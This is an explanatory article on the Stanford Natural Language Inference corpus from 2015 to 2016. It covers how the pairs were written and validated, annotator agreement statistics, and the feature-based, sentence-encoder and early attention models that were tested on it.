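# SNLI accuracy from 2015 to 2016, the plateau near 88%, and benchmark saturation

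## The inference task and how the SNLI corpus was made

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains 570,152 pairs of English sentences, with labels for how the second sentence relates to the first. A group at Stanford University released it in September 2015, and it became one of the standard tests in natural language processing. The best reported accuracy on its test pairs rose from 78.2% at release to about 88% at the end of 2016, but single models gained less than one further point by the middle of 2018. Researchers have since explained this plateau in several ways, and most attribute it to how people wrote and labelled the pairs.

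### The task and its three labels

Natural language inference (NLI), which many papers call recognizing textual entailment, is the task of deciding what one sentence, the premise, implies about the truth of another, the hypothesis. The premise is assumed to be true. The hypothesis is labeled entailment if it follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise does not settle whether it is true.

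These relations are looser than those in formal logic. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* defines one text as entailing another if a person who reads the first would typically conclude that the second is most likely true. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues point out in their slides, *A large annotated corpus of entailments and contradictions*, that SNLI's entailments are also not logically strict and draw on commonsense assumptions.

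The pairs below come from the SNLI development set. Five people labeled each pair as entailment (E), neutral (N) or contradiction (C), and the first label is from the person who wrote the hypothesis.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Votes | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A soccer game with multiple males playing. | Some men are playing a sport. | E E E E E | entailment |
| A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people. | A man is driving down a lonely road. | C C C C C | contradiction |
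| An older and younger man smiling. | Two men are smiling and laughing at the cats playing on the floor. | N N E N N | neutral |
| A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella. | A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella. | N N E C N | neutral |

In the first pair, the "males" could be boys, so a logician might choose neutral, but all five annotators chose entailment. The last pair received all three labels. Neutral seems the sensible answer, since a costume need not be a fairy costume. It is harder to guess why one annotator chose contradiction, and the votes alone don't show whether it was a slip or a considered reading.

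Bowman's (2016) doctoral thesis, *Modeling Natural Language Semantics in Learned Representations*, explains the choice of NLI as a test of language understanding by comparing it with other tasks. A translation system also has to write sentences in another language, so its score mixes two skills. Sentiment analysis (telling a favourable review from a hostile one) tests only a narrow part of meaning, and question answering often depends on searching large stores of facts. An NLI model only has to pick one of three labels, but to pick the right one every time, it would have to handle quantifiers, what pronouns refer to, and what speakers imply, among other things. This argument applies only to a model that is always right, since one that labels 80% or 90% of the pairs correctly may have used some simpler method.

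### Earlier datasets

Neural networks, which most researchers went on to test on SNLI, start with almost no built-in knowledge of grammar or meaning and have to learn it from examples. Before 2015 there were not enough examples. The Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) competitions produced careful hand-labelled sets, but these had fewer than a thousand examples each, according to *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced SNLI. The largest human-labelled set was SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge), which had about 10,000 pairs, 4,500 of them for training. *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models* (Marelli, Menini and colleagues, 2014) describes the pairs as concentrating on grammar and word meaning and leaving out idioms, named entities and telegraphic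 language.

Bowman tried to train neural networks on SICK anyway, but had to supplement it with 600,000 noisy, automatically labeled examples from another collection. The best network reached 76.9% on the SICK test pairs, while the winning system in the 2014 competition had scored 84.6% on the same data. Much larger collections existed, with up to 100 million items, but they paired words, short phrases or sentence fragments, and their labels came wholly or partly from automatic methods.

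### One photograph, one scene

Another problem was that the right label can depend on whether the two sentences describe the same event. The premise "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and the hypothesis "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if both are about the same sinking, but the right label is neutral if they may be about different boats. Annotation needs a rule for such cases, and Bowman and colleagues show that both simple rules, always assuming the same event and never assuming it, cause problems.

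If the two sentences may describe different events, contradictions almost disappear from ordinary language, because nearly any two reports can be true of separate occasions. Only sweeping universal claims still conflict. If the sentences must describe the same event, the boat sentences contradict each other, as most people feel they should. But a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court then also contradicts one about the speaker eating a sandwich for lunch, since no single event fits both, and hardly anyone would call that pair a contradiction. The earlier SICK corpus had the opposite problem. Its annotators did not label a woman in an Egyptian headdress and a woman in an Indian one as a contradiction, reasonably, because a scene can contain two women.

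The Stanford group addressed this problem by making every sentence a caption. The premise and hypothesis both describe one photograph, and the question is whether the second caption could fit a photo that the first one fits. The slides by Bowman and colleagues rework the Ginsburg example this way. A picture of a judge's appointment and a picture of a man with a sandwich are different pictures, so the pair is a contradiction, and the label no longer seems odd. The boat example is also a contradiction under this approach.

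The convention leaves some ambiguity. Given "A dog is lying in the grass", a worker will assume that the photo has only one dog and write contradictions about that dog, though there could be a second. The convention also stretches the word "contradiction" to include sentences unrelated to the premise. One test pair, for example, consists of a sentence about a man playing the saxophone in the street and one about a woman flying across the country. Captions are a narrow kind of English. *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited* (Bowman, 2016), a post on the research group's website, lists tense, reasoning about timelines, opinions and beliefs among the things that scene descriptions leave out.

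### Writing the pairs

For premises the group took ready-made captions from Flickr30k. Young, Lai and colleagues, in *From image descriptions to visual denotations*, had gathered that collection from paid online workers: 158,915 captions for 31,783 images, with an emphasis on people in everyday activities. Because the captions came from strangers and not from the photographers, they tend to say plainly what is in the picture. (About 4,000 of the SNLI training pairs take their premises from a pilot of another caption project, Visual Genome.)

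Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a photo's caption but never the photo, so that the label would depend only on the text. The worker then wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo (the entailment), one that might be true (the neutral hypothesis) and one that was definitely false (the contradiction). The instructions gave the example "Two dogs are running through a field", for which a worker could write "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". About 2,500 workers took part, earning an average of roughly $0.16 per task.

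As a result, the three labels occur about equally often, and blind guessing scores close to 33%. For most pairs, a worker was given the label first and wrote a hypothesis to fit it, which left patterns in the wording that give away the label. Researchers measured these patterns in 2018. According to the slides by Bowman and colleagues, they revised the workers' list of frequently asked questions about ten times during collection to discourage overly regular sentences, and they discarded around 100 pairs that workers or validators had flagged, some because the source caption was a message such as "The image didn't load".

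The hypotheses turned out short, at 8.3 words on average against 14.1 for the premises.

### Validation and agreement

The group had four more workers label each of some 57,000 pairs, about a tenth of the corpus. Together with the original writer's intended label, this gave each pair five votes. A label with at least three votes became the gold label, which researchers use to score models. An early batch contained random guessing, so the group deleted the bad work and restricted the job to about 30 trusted workers. The group had also labelled one batch in every 250 itself, and paid workers a $1 bonus for each answer that matched.

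The votes on the validated pairs fell out like this:

| Result of the five votes | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| All five agree | 58.3% |
| Three or four agree, the author among them | 32.9% |
| Three or four agree, against the author | 6.8% |
| No label gets three votes | 2.0% |

The first two rows add up to 91.2%, the share of pairs whose gold label is the one the author intended. Bowman and colleagues also found that 89.0% of individual labels matched the gold label. This second figure slightly overstates agreement among annotators, because each label helped decide the gold label it was compared with. It is harder to say what either figure implies about the highest score a model could reach.

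Raw agreement also includes agreement by luck, and the usual correction is a statistic called Fleiss' kappa. Let P be the share of cases in which two annotators of the same pair chose the same label, and Pₑ the share to expect if everybody drew labels at random in their overall proportions. Then

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For all of SNLI's validated pairs with five votes, kappa is 0.70. The three labels are about equally common, so chance agreement (Pₑ) is about one third, which puts observed agreement (P) at roughly 0.80. Two annotators of the same pair therefore disagree about one time in five.

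Kappa can also be calculated for one label at a time, by treating every vote as that label or not that label. It is 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and only 0.60 for neutral. One would expect neutral to be lowest because it lies between the other two labels. A reader who reads slightly too much into the premise may choose entailment instead, and one who imagines the scene too specifically may choose contradiction. The example of the woman with the umbrella received a vote for each label. Bowman and colleagues suspected that the kappa values were too low, because they had many annotators who did very unequal amounts of work. They attributed the disagreement partly to the limits of crowdsourcing and partly to real uncertainty in the task.

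The other nine tenths of the corpus, about 513,000 pairs, have only the label their writer intended, with no check by other annotators. All of these pairs are in the training data. If annotators had checked them and disagreed with the writers as often as in the validated part, about one in eleven of the writers' labels would not have had majority support.

### The test set

The corpus has a fixed split of 550,152 pairs for training, 10,000 for development (checking a model while building it) and 10,000 for the final test. No caption from Flickr30k appears in more than one part, and every development and test pair went through validation. Researchers drop pairs without a gold label because there is no right answer to score against. *A Sequential Neural Encoder with Latent Structured Description for Modeling Sentences* (2017) gives the usual counts after that step as 549,367, 9,842 and 9,824.

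The test set has 9,824 pairs, so one percentage point of accuracy is about 98 pairs. A gain of a tenth of a point, the sort of margin that separated many published models after 2016, is about ten pairs.

In January 2016 Bowman drew 100 test pairs at random and tagged them by hand for what they demand of a reader. In 47, the right label depended on commonsense knowledge. For example, "A girl makes a snow angel" entails that she is playing in snow, but only a reader who knows how snow angels are made can infer this. In 28, a word in the premise entailed or contradicted a word in the hypothesis, as "duck" entails "bird". Three pairs had pronouns that refer back to the premise, two had idioms, and one had a hypothesis with an inserted negation. The low count of negations was good news at the time, because adding "not" to the premise is the way to write a contradiction that takes the least effort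 and is easiest for a program to spot, and SICK had a fair number of such pairs.

These figures are rough, as Bowman says. In a sample of 100, a count of 47 is compatible with about 37% to 57% of the test set. The tagging was also one person's judgement, and Bowman's July 2016 thesis gives a world-knowledge count of 49 in a sample of the same size.

The thesis also checks the full test set for shortcuts. Hypotheses of the form "There is" or "There are" make up 3.8% of it, and 64.4% of those are entailments. Hypotheses that add a "not" missing from the premise make up 1.4%, and fewer than half of those are contradictions. Hypotheses made only by deleting words from the premise make up 2.5%, and 98% of those are entailments. Bowman concluded that there was no significant regularity a model could exploit. That conclusion holds up well enough for the patterns he checked, since each is either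 rare or unreliable, but he checked only a few, and most concerned how a hypothesis differs from its premise.

### How a neural network handles a pair

A neural network is a chain of mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. It works on vectors, which are lists of numbers, so each word must first be turned into a vector, called a word embedding. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar embeddings, which helps a model handle words that are rare in its training data. For their first SNLI models, Bowman and colleagues started from GloVe, a ready-made set of embeddings with 300 numbers per word, computed from a very large body of text.

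Sentences differ in length, while most parts of a network need an input of fixed size. A recurrent network gets round this by taking the words one at a time and updating a running summary, the hidden state. At word number t it computes

h(t) = φ(M[h(t−1); x(t)] + b).

Here x(t) is the embedding of the current word, h(t−1) is the summary of the words before it, and the square brackets denote stacking the two into one longer vector. M and b are parameters, and φ is a function that maps each number into a fixed range. After the last word, h represents the whole sentence.

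The weakness of this plain version is that the summary passes through the full computation at every word, and what the first words contributed tends to wash out. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second vector, c, as a longer-lasting memory:

c(t) = f ⊙ c(t−1) + i ⊙ g.

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The vector g holds new content from the current word, and f and i are "gates" whose entries lie between 0 and 1. Where f is near 1, the old memory is kept, and where i is near 1, new content is added. A third gate controls how much of the memory appears in the hidden state. The network recomputes all the gates at each word using learned parameters. Because the memory changes mostly by addition, information from early in a sentence can last to the end. Most of the SNLI models of 2015 to 2018 contain LSTMs or close variants of them.

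The model's last step is a softmax classifier, which takes one score per label. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the outputs are positive and sum to 1. Scores of 0.7, −0.1 and −0.9 become probabilities of about 0.61, 0.27 and 0.12. The model chooses the label with the highest probability.

Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps. Each step takes a small batch of training pairs, measures how much probability the model gave to the correct labels, calculates which direction to move each parameter to raise that probability, and moves them all a little. This is repeated many thousands of times, usually until accuracy on the development pairs stops improving. Training accuracy is the share of training pairs that the finished model labels correctly, and test accuracy is the same share for test pairs, which were not used to adjust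 the parameters. A network with enough parameters can memorise its training set, so only test accuracy indicates how well it handles new sentences. The two can differ widely when training data is limited. An LSTM that Bowman and colleagues trained on SICK alone labelled 100.0% of its training pairs correctly and 71.3% of the test pairs, where answering "neutral" every time would have scored 56.7%.

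## Baselines and sentence encoders, August 2015 to July 2016

The best SNLI score at release, 78.2%, came from a classifier without a neural network. Bowman and colleagues chose its features by hand, and training only set how strongly each feature counts for or against each label. They also trained three small sentence encoders, neural networks that turn each sentence into one vector without using the other sentence. The best of these scored 77.6%, and by July 2016 the best sentence encoder had reached 84.6%. New encoder designs account for only part of this rise, because researchers also changed the networks' size, their tuning, and how the two vectors are compared.

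### The feature-based classifier

Researchers call each such observation a feature. The classifier had six kinds:

- the BLEU score of the hypothesis against the premise, a measure from machine translation that counts shared runs of one to four words
- the difference in length between the two sentences
- how many words the sentences share, as a count and as a percentage, over all words and over nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs only
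- every single word and every two-word sequence in the hypothesis
- every pair of words, one from each sentence, with the same part of speech
- every pair of two-word sequences, one from each sentence, whose second words have the same part of speech

For the premise "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and the hypothesis "A man is driving down a lonely road", the classifier has a feature for the word pair "crowd" and "road", because both are nouns, and another for the two-word sequences "a crowd" and "lonely road". Each feature has its own weight for each label. The classifier adds up the weights and picks the label with the highest total. It does not try to match parts of one sentence to parts of the other.

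Bowman and colleagues then removed features to find out which ones mattered. With only BLEU, length and overlap, the classifier scored 50.4%, compared with about 34% for always answering "entailment". Removing only the pairs of two-word sequences lowered its accuracy by 6.6 points, to 71.6%. (They call this version "Unigrams Only", but by their description it still has the two-word sequences from the hypothesis.) On the much smaller SICK corpus, removing the same pairs lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Any particular combination of four words is rare, so a classifier needs many examples to set useful weights for these features. Bowman and colleagues think the features let it pick up things like explicit negation and adjectives that modify nouns. The features also make memorising easy, and the full classifier labelled 99.7% of its training examples correctly.

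With only 100 training pairs, the full classifier already did better than the version without word features. One of its strongest signs of entailment was "playing" in the premise with "outside" in the hypothesis. This works because most of the photos show outdoor scenes, so the classifier had learned about the content of Flickr photos as well as about English.

Older entailment software did less well. The group tried two programs from the Excitement Open Platform, a public entailment toolkit. Both programs only decide whether or not a pair is an entailment. The better one, with added dictionaries of word relations, scored 75.0%, compared with 66% for always answering "not an entailment". The group could only run systems that could handle a corpus this large, so this is a weak test of the earlier methods.

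### Three small neural networks

The three networks differed only in how they turned a sentence into a vector of 100 numbers.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of word embeddings | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| Plain recurrent network | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| LSTM | 84.8% | 77.6% |
| Feature-based classifier | 99.7% | 78.2% |

Summing the embeddings discards word order, so "a man bit a dog" and "a dog bit a man" get the same vector. Surprisingly, the plain recurrent network, which processes the words in order, did worse. It also did worse on the training pairs, so memorising them can't be the explanation. More likely it failed to learn, as expected of a network that loses information about early words. The LSTM, designed to avoid that problem, scored 5.4 points higher than the plain network. Its accuracy moved by up to half a point between checks near the end of training,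 so its 0.6-point deficit to the feature-based classifier is effectively a tie.

Bowman and colleagues expected the networks to overtake the classifier. When they trained the LSTM and the classifier on increasing portions of the corpus, both were still improving at its full size, the LSTM slightly faster. The LSTM's training accuracy was also only 7 points above its test accuracy, compared with more than 21 points for the classifier, so they thought much larger networks would perform better.

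The errors that all the models shared suggested what else to improve. Some involved single words. The models missed the relation between "beach" and "surf", or "sprinter" and "runner", though these pairs are common in the training data. Other examples required knowledge of the world. A race car driver who leaps from a burning car is escaping danger, but the LSTM and the classifier both labeled this pair neutral. In other cases, the models seemed to match words while ignoring who did what to whom. Given a premise in which a German shepherd is biting a man in padded arm protection, every model labeled "A man bit a dog" an entailment. Bowman and colleagues predicted that a model with explicit information about sentence structure would do better on such cases, and several of the next encoders used grammatical trees.

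### How a sentence encoder labels a pair

The procedure is the same whatever encoder one uses:

1. Look up the embedding of each word.
2. Run the encoder on the premise to get a vector u.
3. Run the same encoder, with the same parameters, on the hypothesis to get a vector v.
4. Join u and v into one longer vector.
5. Pass that vector through a small classifier, which ends in a softmax over the three labels.

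In the 2015 networks, the sentence vectors u and v had 100 numbers each, and the classifier had three layers that each output 200 numbers. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters, then applies a simple function to each entry of the result. Training usually adjusts the encoder and the classifier together, so the encoder learns to keep the information about a sentence that helps the classifier choose a label.

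The Stanford NLP Group's web page *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, which hosts the corpus and a leaderboard of published results, lists sentence encoders separately. These models must compute a vector for each of the two sentences independently and choose the label from those vectors alone.

Researchers had several reasons to accept this restriction, including a scientific one. If the classifier receives only u and v, a high score means that the vectors hold much of the sentences' meaning. In January 2016 Bowman recommended SNLI for comparing encoders, partly because the task requires so much of the vectors.

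Another was reuse, since a vector that doesn't depend on a second sentence can serve in other tasks. The release paper tested this on a small scale. An LSTM trained on SNLI and then on SICK got 80.8% on the SICK test pairs, against 71.3% for one trained on SICK alone. Without the extra training on SICK, it scored 46.7%, less than one gets by always answering "neutral", so what it had learned did not carry over by itself. Later results were better. In *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) found that an encoder trained on such data produced vectors that were more useful across a range of other tasks than those from methods that learn from unlabelled text.

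Speed was also a practical reason to encode each sentence separately. A search engine or chatbot can compute the vectors of its stored sentences in advance. When a question comes in, it only has to encode the question and do a quick comparison with each stored vector.

The drawback of this rule is that the encoder has to summarise a sentence before anything indicates which details will matter. One SNLI premise describes a man with glasses and a ragged costume who plays a Jaguar electric guitar and sings while a drummer accompanies him. The hypothesis could be about any of these details, so the encoder has to represent them all in a few hundred numbers. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged from the start that the rule excludes possibly stronger models that compare the sentences word by word. By January 2016, one model with cross-sentence attention had reached 86.1%, four points more than the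 best encoder.

The leaderboard gives these figures for the encoders up to the end of 2016. Parameter counts leave out the word embeddings.

| Encoder | Date | Parameters | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100D LSTM | Aug 2015 | 220,000 | 84.8% | 77.6% |
| GRU with skip-thought pretraining | Nov 2015 | 15 million | 98.8% | 81.4% |
| Tree-based CNN | Dec 2015 | 3.5 million | 83.3% | 82.1% |
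| 300D LSTM | Mar 2016 | 3.0 million | 83.9% | 80.6% |
| SPINN, with parses supplied | Mar 2016 | 3.7 million | 89.2% | 83.2% |
| BiLSTM with averaging | May 2016 | 2.0 million | 86.4% | 83.3% |
| BiLSTM with intra-attention | May 2016 | 2.8 million | 84.5% | 84.2% |
| Neural tree indexer | Jul 2016 | 4.0 million | 82.5% | 83.4% |
| Neural semantic encoder | Jul 2016 | 3.0 million | 86.2% | 84.6% |

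("300D" means that the vectors have 300 numbers.)

### Pretrained sentence vectors

The 81.4% entry comes from *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language* (Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues, 2015), but it isn't the score of the method that paper proposes.

Their method treats entailment as an ordering. "Woman walking her dog in a park" is more specific than "woman walking her dog", and the second follows from the first. Vendrov and colleagues trained an encoder to place sentences so that, when a premise with vector u entails a hypothesis with vector v, every entry of u is at least as large as the matching entry of v. The penalty for breaking this rule is

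E(u, v) = ‖max(0, v − u)‖²,

which is zero when the order holds and grows with each entry where the hypothesis exceeds the premise. The rule has a direction, as entailment does. With an ordinary symmetric measure of similarity in its place, accuracy dropped from 88.6% to 79.3%. But the method can only separate entailments from everything else, so the 88.6% is for two classes and says nothing about the three-way task.

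For comparison, Vendrov and colleagues also trained a more conventional model that could do both the two-class and three-class versions of the task, and the leaderboard lists this model. It uses skip-thought vectors, which come from an encoder trained to predict the sentences before and after a given sentence in running text. The encoder is a GRU (gated recurrent unit) network, a close relative of the LSTM. They left it unchanged and trained only a classifier on u, v and the absolute difference |u − v|. The model scored 87.7% on two classes and 81.5% on three, which the leaderboard gives as 81.4%.

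An encoder that had never trained on SNLI beat the 2015 LSTM by almost four points. Pretraining probably explains part of the gain, but the classifier was also much larger, with two layers of 1,000 units each, and Vendrov and colleagues had tuned its size and settings. It also took the difference between the vectors as an extra input, and the next paper showed how much that alone can help.

### The tree-based CNN and the matching vector

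In *Natural Language Inference by Tree-Based Convolution and Heuristic Matching*, Mou, Men and colleagues (2015) changed both the encoder and the method for joining the vectors.

Their encoder is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in its input. An ordinary CNN for text looks at neighbouring words. This one first runs a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, and gets a tree that links each word to the words that depend on it. In "riding bicycles on the streets", "bicycles" and "streets" both hang from "riding". At each word p with dependents c₁ to cₙ, the detectors compute

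y = f(Wₚp + ΣWᵣcᵢ + b),

where the matrix Wᵣ depends on the grammatical relation, so that an object and a place go through different parameters. The function f sets negative entries to zero. This gives one vector per word of the tree. The network keeps the largest value in each position across all these vectors, a step called max pooling, and a last layer mixes the result into the sentence vector.

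The other change is the matching vector. Instead of only placing u and v end to end, Mou and colleagues gave the classifier

m = [u; v; u − v; u ∘ v],

where ∘ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry (the operation written ⊙ in the LSTM formula). The difference is near zero where the sentences have similar values. An entry of the product is large and positive only where both vectors have large values of the same sign. They tested the parts separately:

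| What the classifier sees | Development accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| u ∘ v | 73.8% | 72.5% |
| u − v | 79.9% | 79.3% |
| u and v | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| u, v and u ∘ v | 81.6% | 80.7% |
| u, v and u − v | 81.7% | 81.6% |
| All four parts | 82.4% | 82.1% |

The gain from u − v is surprising because the difference adds no information to u and v. A layer that applies a matrix W to u − v computes Wu − Wv, and a layer with u and v as inputs can compute the same result by applying W to u and −W to v. The classifier could therefore have learned the difference from u and v, but it did better when the difference was supplied as an input. Mou and colleagues concluded that the extra input makes training easier without making the model more powerful.

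The full matching vector added 2.8 points on the test set and 1.6 on the development set, so two points is a fair estimate of its effect. With only u and v, the tree-based CNN scored 79.3% and an ordinary CNN scored 77.0%. The matching vector therefore accounts for more of the 4.5-point gap between the 2015 LSTM and the tree-based CNN than the encoder does. The encoder's share also includes the effects of the increase from 100 to 300 dimensions and of different word embeddings, which Mou and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia.

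Computing the matching vector took only 1.71% of the running time, and most later sentence encoders used the same vector or a close variant.

### A larger LSTM

Bowman, Gauthier and colleagues retrained the LSTM as a baseline for their new model in *A Fast Unified Model for Parsing and Sentence Understanding* (2016). The retrained LSTM reached 80.6% on the test set, three points above the 2015 version. Its training accuracy was slightly lower, so the improvement did not come from fitting the training data more closely.

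The group changed almost everything around the LSTM. They used vectors of 300 numbers and fed the matching vector into a classifier with layers of 1,024 units. They also kept the GloVe embeddings fixed, added batch normalization (which rescales a layer's inputs to steady training), and searched at random for good settings. They did not test these changes one at a time.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), which introduced a successor to SNLI, reports a new test of the simplest network, which sums word embeddings and ignores word order. The network scored 80.6% on SNLI, up from 75.3% in 2015 and level with the 300D LSTM. A bidirectional LSTM in the same experiments scored 81.5%. Changes outside the encoder had therefore added about five points, while replacing the sum with an LSTM added less than one.

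### SPINN and the value of trees

The new model was SPINN, the Stack-augmented Parser-Interpreter Neural Network. It follows a sentence's grammatical tree to build a representation of its meaning, combining words into phrases and phrases into longer ones. It can also construct the tree itself during its single pass through the sentence.

It borrows its method from shift-reduce parsing. The words wait in a queue called the buffer, and finished pieces sit on a stack. At each step there are two options. SHIFT moves the next word from the buffer to the top of the stack. REDUCE takes the top two pieces off the stack, combines them into one and puts the result back. For "the cat sat down", the steps are:

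| Step | Action | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SHIFT | the |
| 2 | SHIFT | the, cat |
| 3 | REDUCE | (the cat) |
| 4 | SHIFT | (the cat), sat |
| 5 | SHIFT | (the cat), sat, down |
| 6 | REDUCE | (the cat), (sat down) |
| 7 | REDUCE | ((the cat) (sat down)) |

A sentence of N words always takes 2N − 1 steps. In SPINN every piece on the stack is a vector, and the vector left at the end represents the sentence. REDUCE combines two pieces with a version of the LSTM that has two memories to draw on where the ordinary one has a single earlier state:

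c = f₁ ⊙ c₁ + f₂ ⊙ c₂ + i ⊙ g.

Here c₁ and c₂ are the memories of the left and right pieces, and each has its own gate for how much to keep.

At each step, a small second network, the tracking LSTM, takes in the next word in the buffer and the top two pieces on the stack, and updates a rough summary of the sentence so far. SPINN feeds this summary into REDUCE because a pure tree model combines a word with its neighbour without any wider context to show which sense of the word is meant. A softmax classifier, trained to copy the Stanford Parser's choices, can also use the summary to choose between SHIFT and REDUCE.

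Bowman and colleagues tested the model with and without its tracking LSTM. Using trees from the Stanford Parser and no tracking LSTM, it scored 80.9%, only 0.3 points more than the plain LSTM. Adding the tracking LSTM raised the score to 83.2%, the figure on the leaderboard, but this model was still given its parses. The version that produces its own parses scored 82.6%.

The tree alone thus gained almost nothing, while the combination of tree and sequence gained 2.6 points. The exact gains are somewhat uncertain because the group tuned each version separately with eight random sets of settings, and some versions may have gotten better settings by chance. The tree models had an advantage where one would expect it. On pairs with a negation in the hypothesis but not the premise, the LSTM got 67% right and all three tree models got more than 73%. On pairs with a premise of 20 words or more,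 the LSTM scored 76.7% and the model with 83.2% overall accuracy scored 80.2%.

The trees may not have to be grammatical. The version that does its own parsing agreed with the Stanford Parser on 92.4% of steps, but its mistakes were spread so evenly across sentences that most got a partly invalid sequence of steps, which left out a few words or included some of the blank padding. It still beat the LSTM by two points. Bowman and colleagues suspected that it used the tree for short phrases and the tracking LSTM to join them.

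Munkhdalai and Yu (2016), in *Neural Tree Indexers for Text Understanding*, did not use a parser. Their encoder pads the sentence with blanks, joins neighbours in pairs, and keeps joining the results in pairs until one vector remains, regardless of grammar. This scored 82.4%. When they ran an LSTM over the words first and built the tree on its outputs, it scored 83.4%, about the same as SPINN with trees from a parser. *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?* (2017) compared an LSTM with several models that use conventional grammatical trees, and the LSTM matched or beat all of them on SNLI. The tree models' earlier lead over LSTMs was probably partly due to LSTMs that had not been trained as well as they could be.

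### Reading in both directions

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Natural Language Inference using Bidirectional LSTM model and Inner-Attention*, returned to reading sentences as sequences. A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, runs one LSTM over the words from left to right and another from right to left. It joins their hidden states at each word, so the word's vector reflects the words before and after it. Liu and colleagues averaged these vectors to get the sentence vector and used the matching vector for the comparison. This simple model scored 83.3%, level with the best version of SPINN, with about half as many parameters.

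They then replaced the plain average with a weighted one. If yₜ is the BiLSTM's vector for word t, and r is the plain average, the model computes

mₜ = tanh(Ayₜ + Br), α = softmax(w · m₁, w · m₂, …), u = Σαₜyₜ,

where A, B and w are parameters. The average r acts as a first impression of the sentence. The model scores each word against it, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and averages again with those weights. Liu and colleagues called this inner attention, and the leaderboard calls it intra-attention. It looks only within one sentence, so u and v remain independent. Accuracy rose to 84.2%. In a few examples that they picked by hand, the larger weights went to nouns, verbs and adjectives.

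Another version scored 85.0%, but the leaderboard does not count it as a sentence encoder. Before encoding the premise and hypothesis, it deletes every word they share. In one pair, both sentences describe two men in polo shirts and tan pants, but the men are having "a pleasant conversation about photograph" in one and "a heated discussion about Canon" in the other. Deleting the shared words leaves little except the words that differ, which makes the contradiction easier to find. But it also makes the premise's vector depend on the hypothesis and gives the model a crude form of word-by-word comparison.

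Inner attention raised accuracy by 0.9 points in a direct comparison, which most of these papers lack. But small changes to the input also affected accuracy. Feeding the network one of the two sentences twice raised or lowered it by 0.4 points, depending on which one was repeated.

Results from different groups are even harder to compare. In 2017, Conneau and colleagues trained seven encoders in a common setup. Their BiLSTM with averaging scored 78.2%, five points below Liu and colleagues' version, although its vectors were much larger. The two groups used different training methods and classifiers, and Conneau and colleagues chose vector sizes based on the encoders' performance on other tasks. Still, the gap between these two versions of nominally the same encoder is larger than the entire rise from the 300D LSTM to the best encoder of 2016. Within the common setup, a form of inner attention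 scored 82.5%, and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each position, scored 84.5%.

### Neural semantic encoders

*Neural Semantic Encoders* (Munkhdalai and Yu, 2016) describes the best encoder of 2016, which has a memory it can rewrite. The memory starts with one slot per word, filled with that word's embedding. The encoder then processes the sentence one word at a time, performing three operations at each word.

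1. Read: an LSTM takes in the current word and produces a vector, which the model compares with every slot. A softmax turns the comparisons into weights z₁, z₂ and so on, and the model retrieves the weighted average of the slots.
2. Compose: a small network combines the retrieved content with the LSTM's output.
3. Write: a second LSTM turns the result into a new vector h, and the model updates each slot j to (1 − zⱼ)mⱼ + zⱼh.

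Here mⱼ is the old content of the slot. The model mostly overwrites a slot it has just read heavily and leaves the others almost unchanged. Because all the words are in memory from the start, the encoder can draw on a later word while it processes an earlier one. The last h is the sentence vector.

This model scored 84.6%. Munkhdalai and Yu raised accuracy to 84.8% by letting the hypothesis encoder also read and write the premise's memory, and then to 85.4% by adding attention over the premise. Unlike the first model, these two versions do not encode the sentences independently.

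Those two variants add connections between the sentences, so neither shows what the memory contributes within one sentence. The encoder has two LSTMs and an extra network between them, and a plain stack of two LSTMs with the same classifier and settings might have scored nearly as well. The lead over the BiLSTM with inner attention is 0.4 points, or about 40 test pairs. For *Neural Network Models for Paraphrase Identification, Semantic Textual Similarity, Natural Language Inference* (2018), Lan and Xu rebuilt several SNLI models in one software framework, and five of the six scores they could check were 0.5 to 1.5 points below the published ones. They suspected lighter tuning, running each model only once, and differences between software toolkits. With that much variation, a 0.4-point lead is too small to show which of the two encoders is better.

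The Stanford NLP Group lists no better sentence encoder from the rest of 2016, though later ones reached 87.4% by 2018.

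## Attention between the two sentences, September 2015 to June 2016

Models with cross-sentence attention, which lets a model use the individual words of one sentence while it processes the other, soon did better than the sentence encoders. They reached 83.5% in September 2015, 86.1% in December and 86.8% in June 2016, when the best sentence encoder scored 84.2%. One of the June 2016 models ignores word order completely and scored 86.3%, so the right label in SNLI probably rarely depends on word order.

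### Attention as a weighted average

Attention starts with a vector q, which represents whatever the model is working on, and a list of vectors y₁ to yₙ, usually one for each word of a sentence. The model scores how well each of them matches q, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average:

eᵢ = s(q, yᵢ), α = softmax(e₁, …, eₙ), r = Σαᵢyᵢ.

Three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so r is mostly the first word's vector. The scoring function s usually has its own parameters, which training adjusts along with the rest of the network, so nobody has to mark which words belong together. Liu and colleagues' inner attention works the same way, except that q and the words come from the same sentence.

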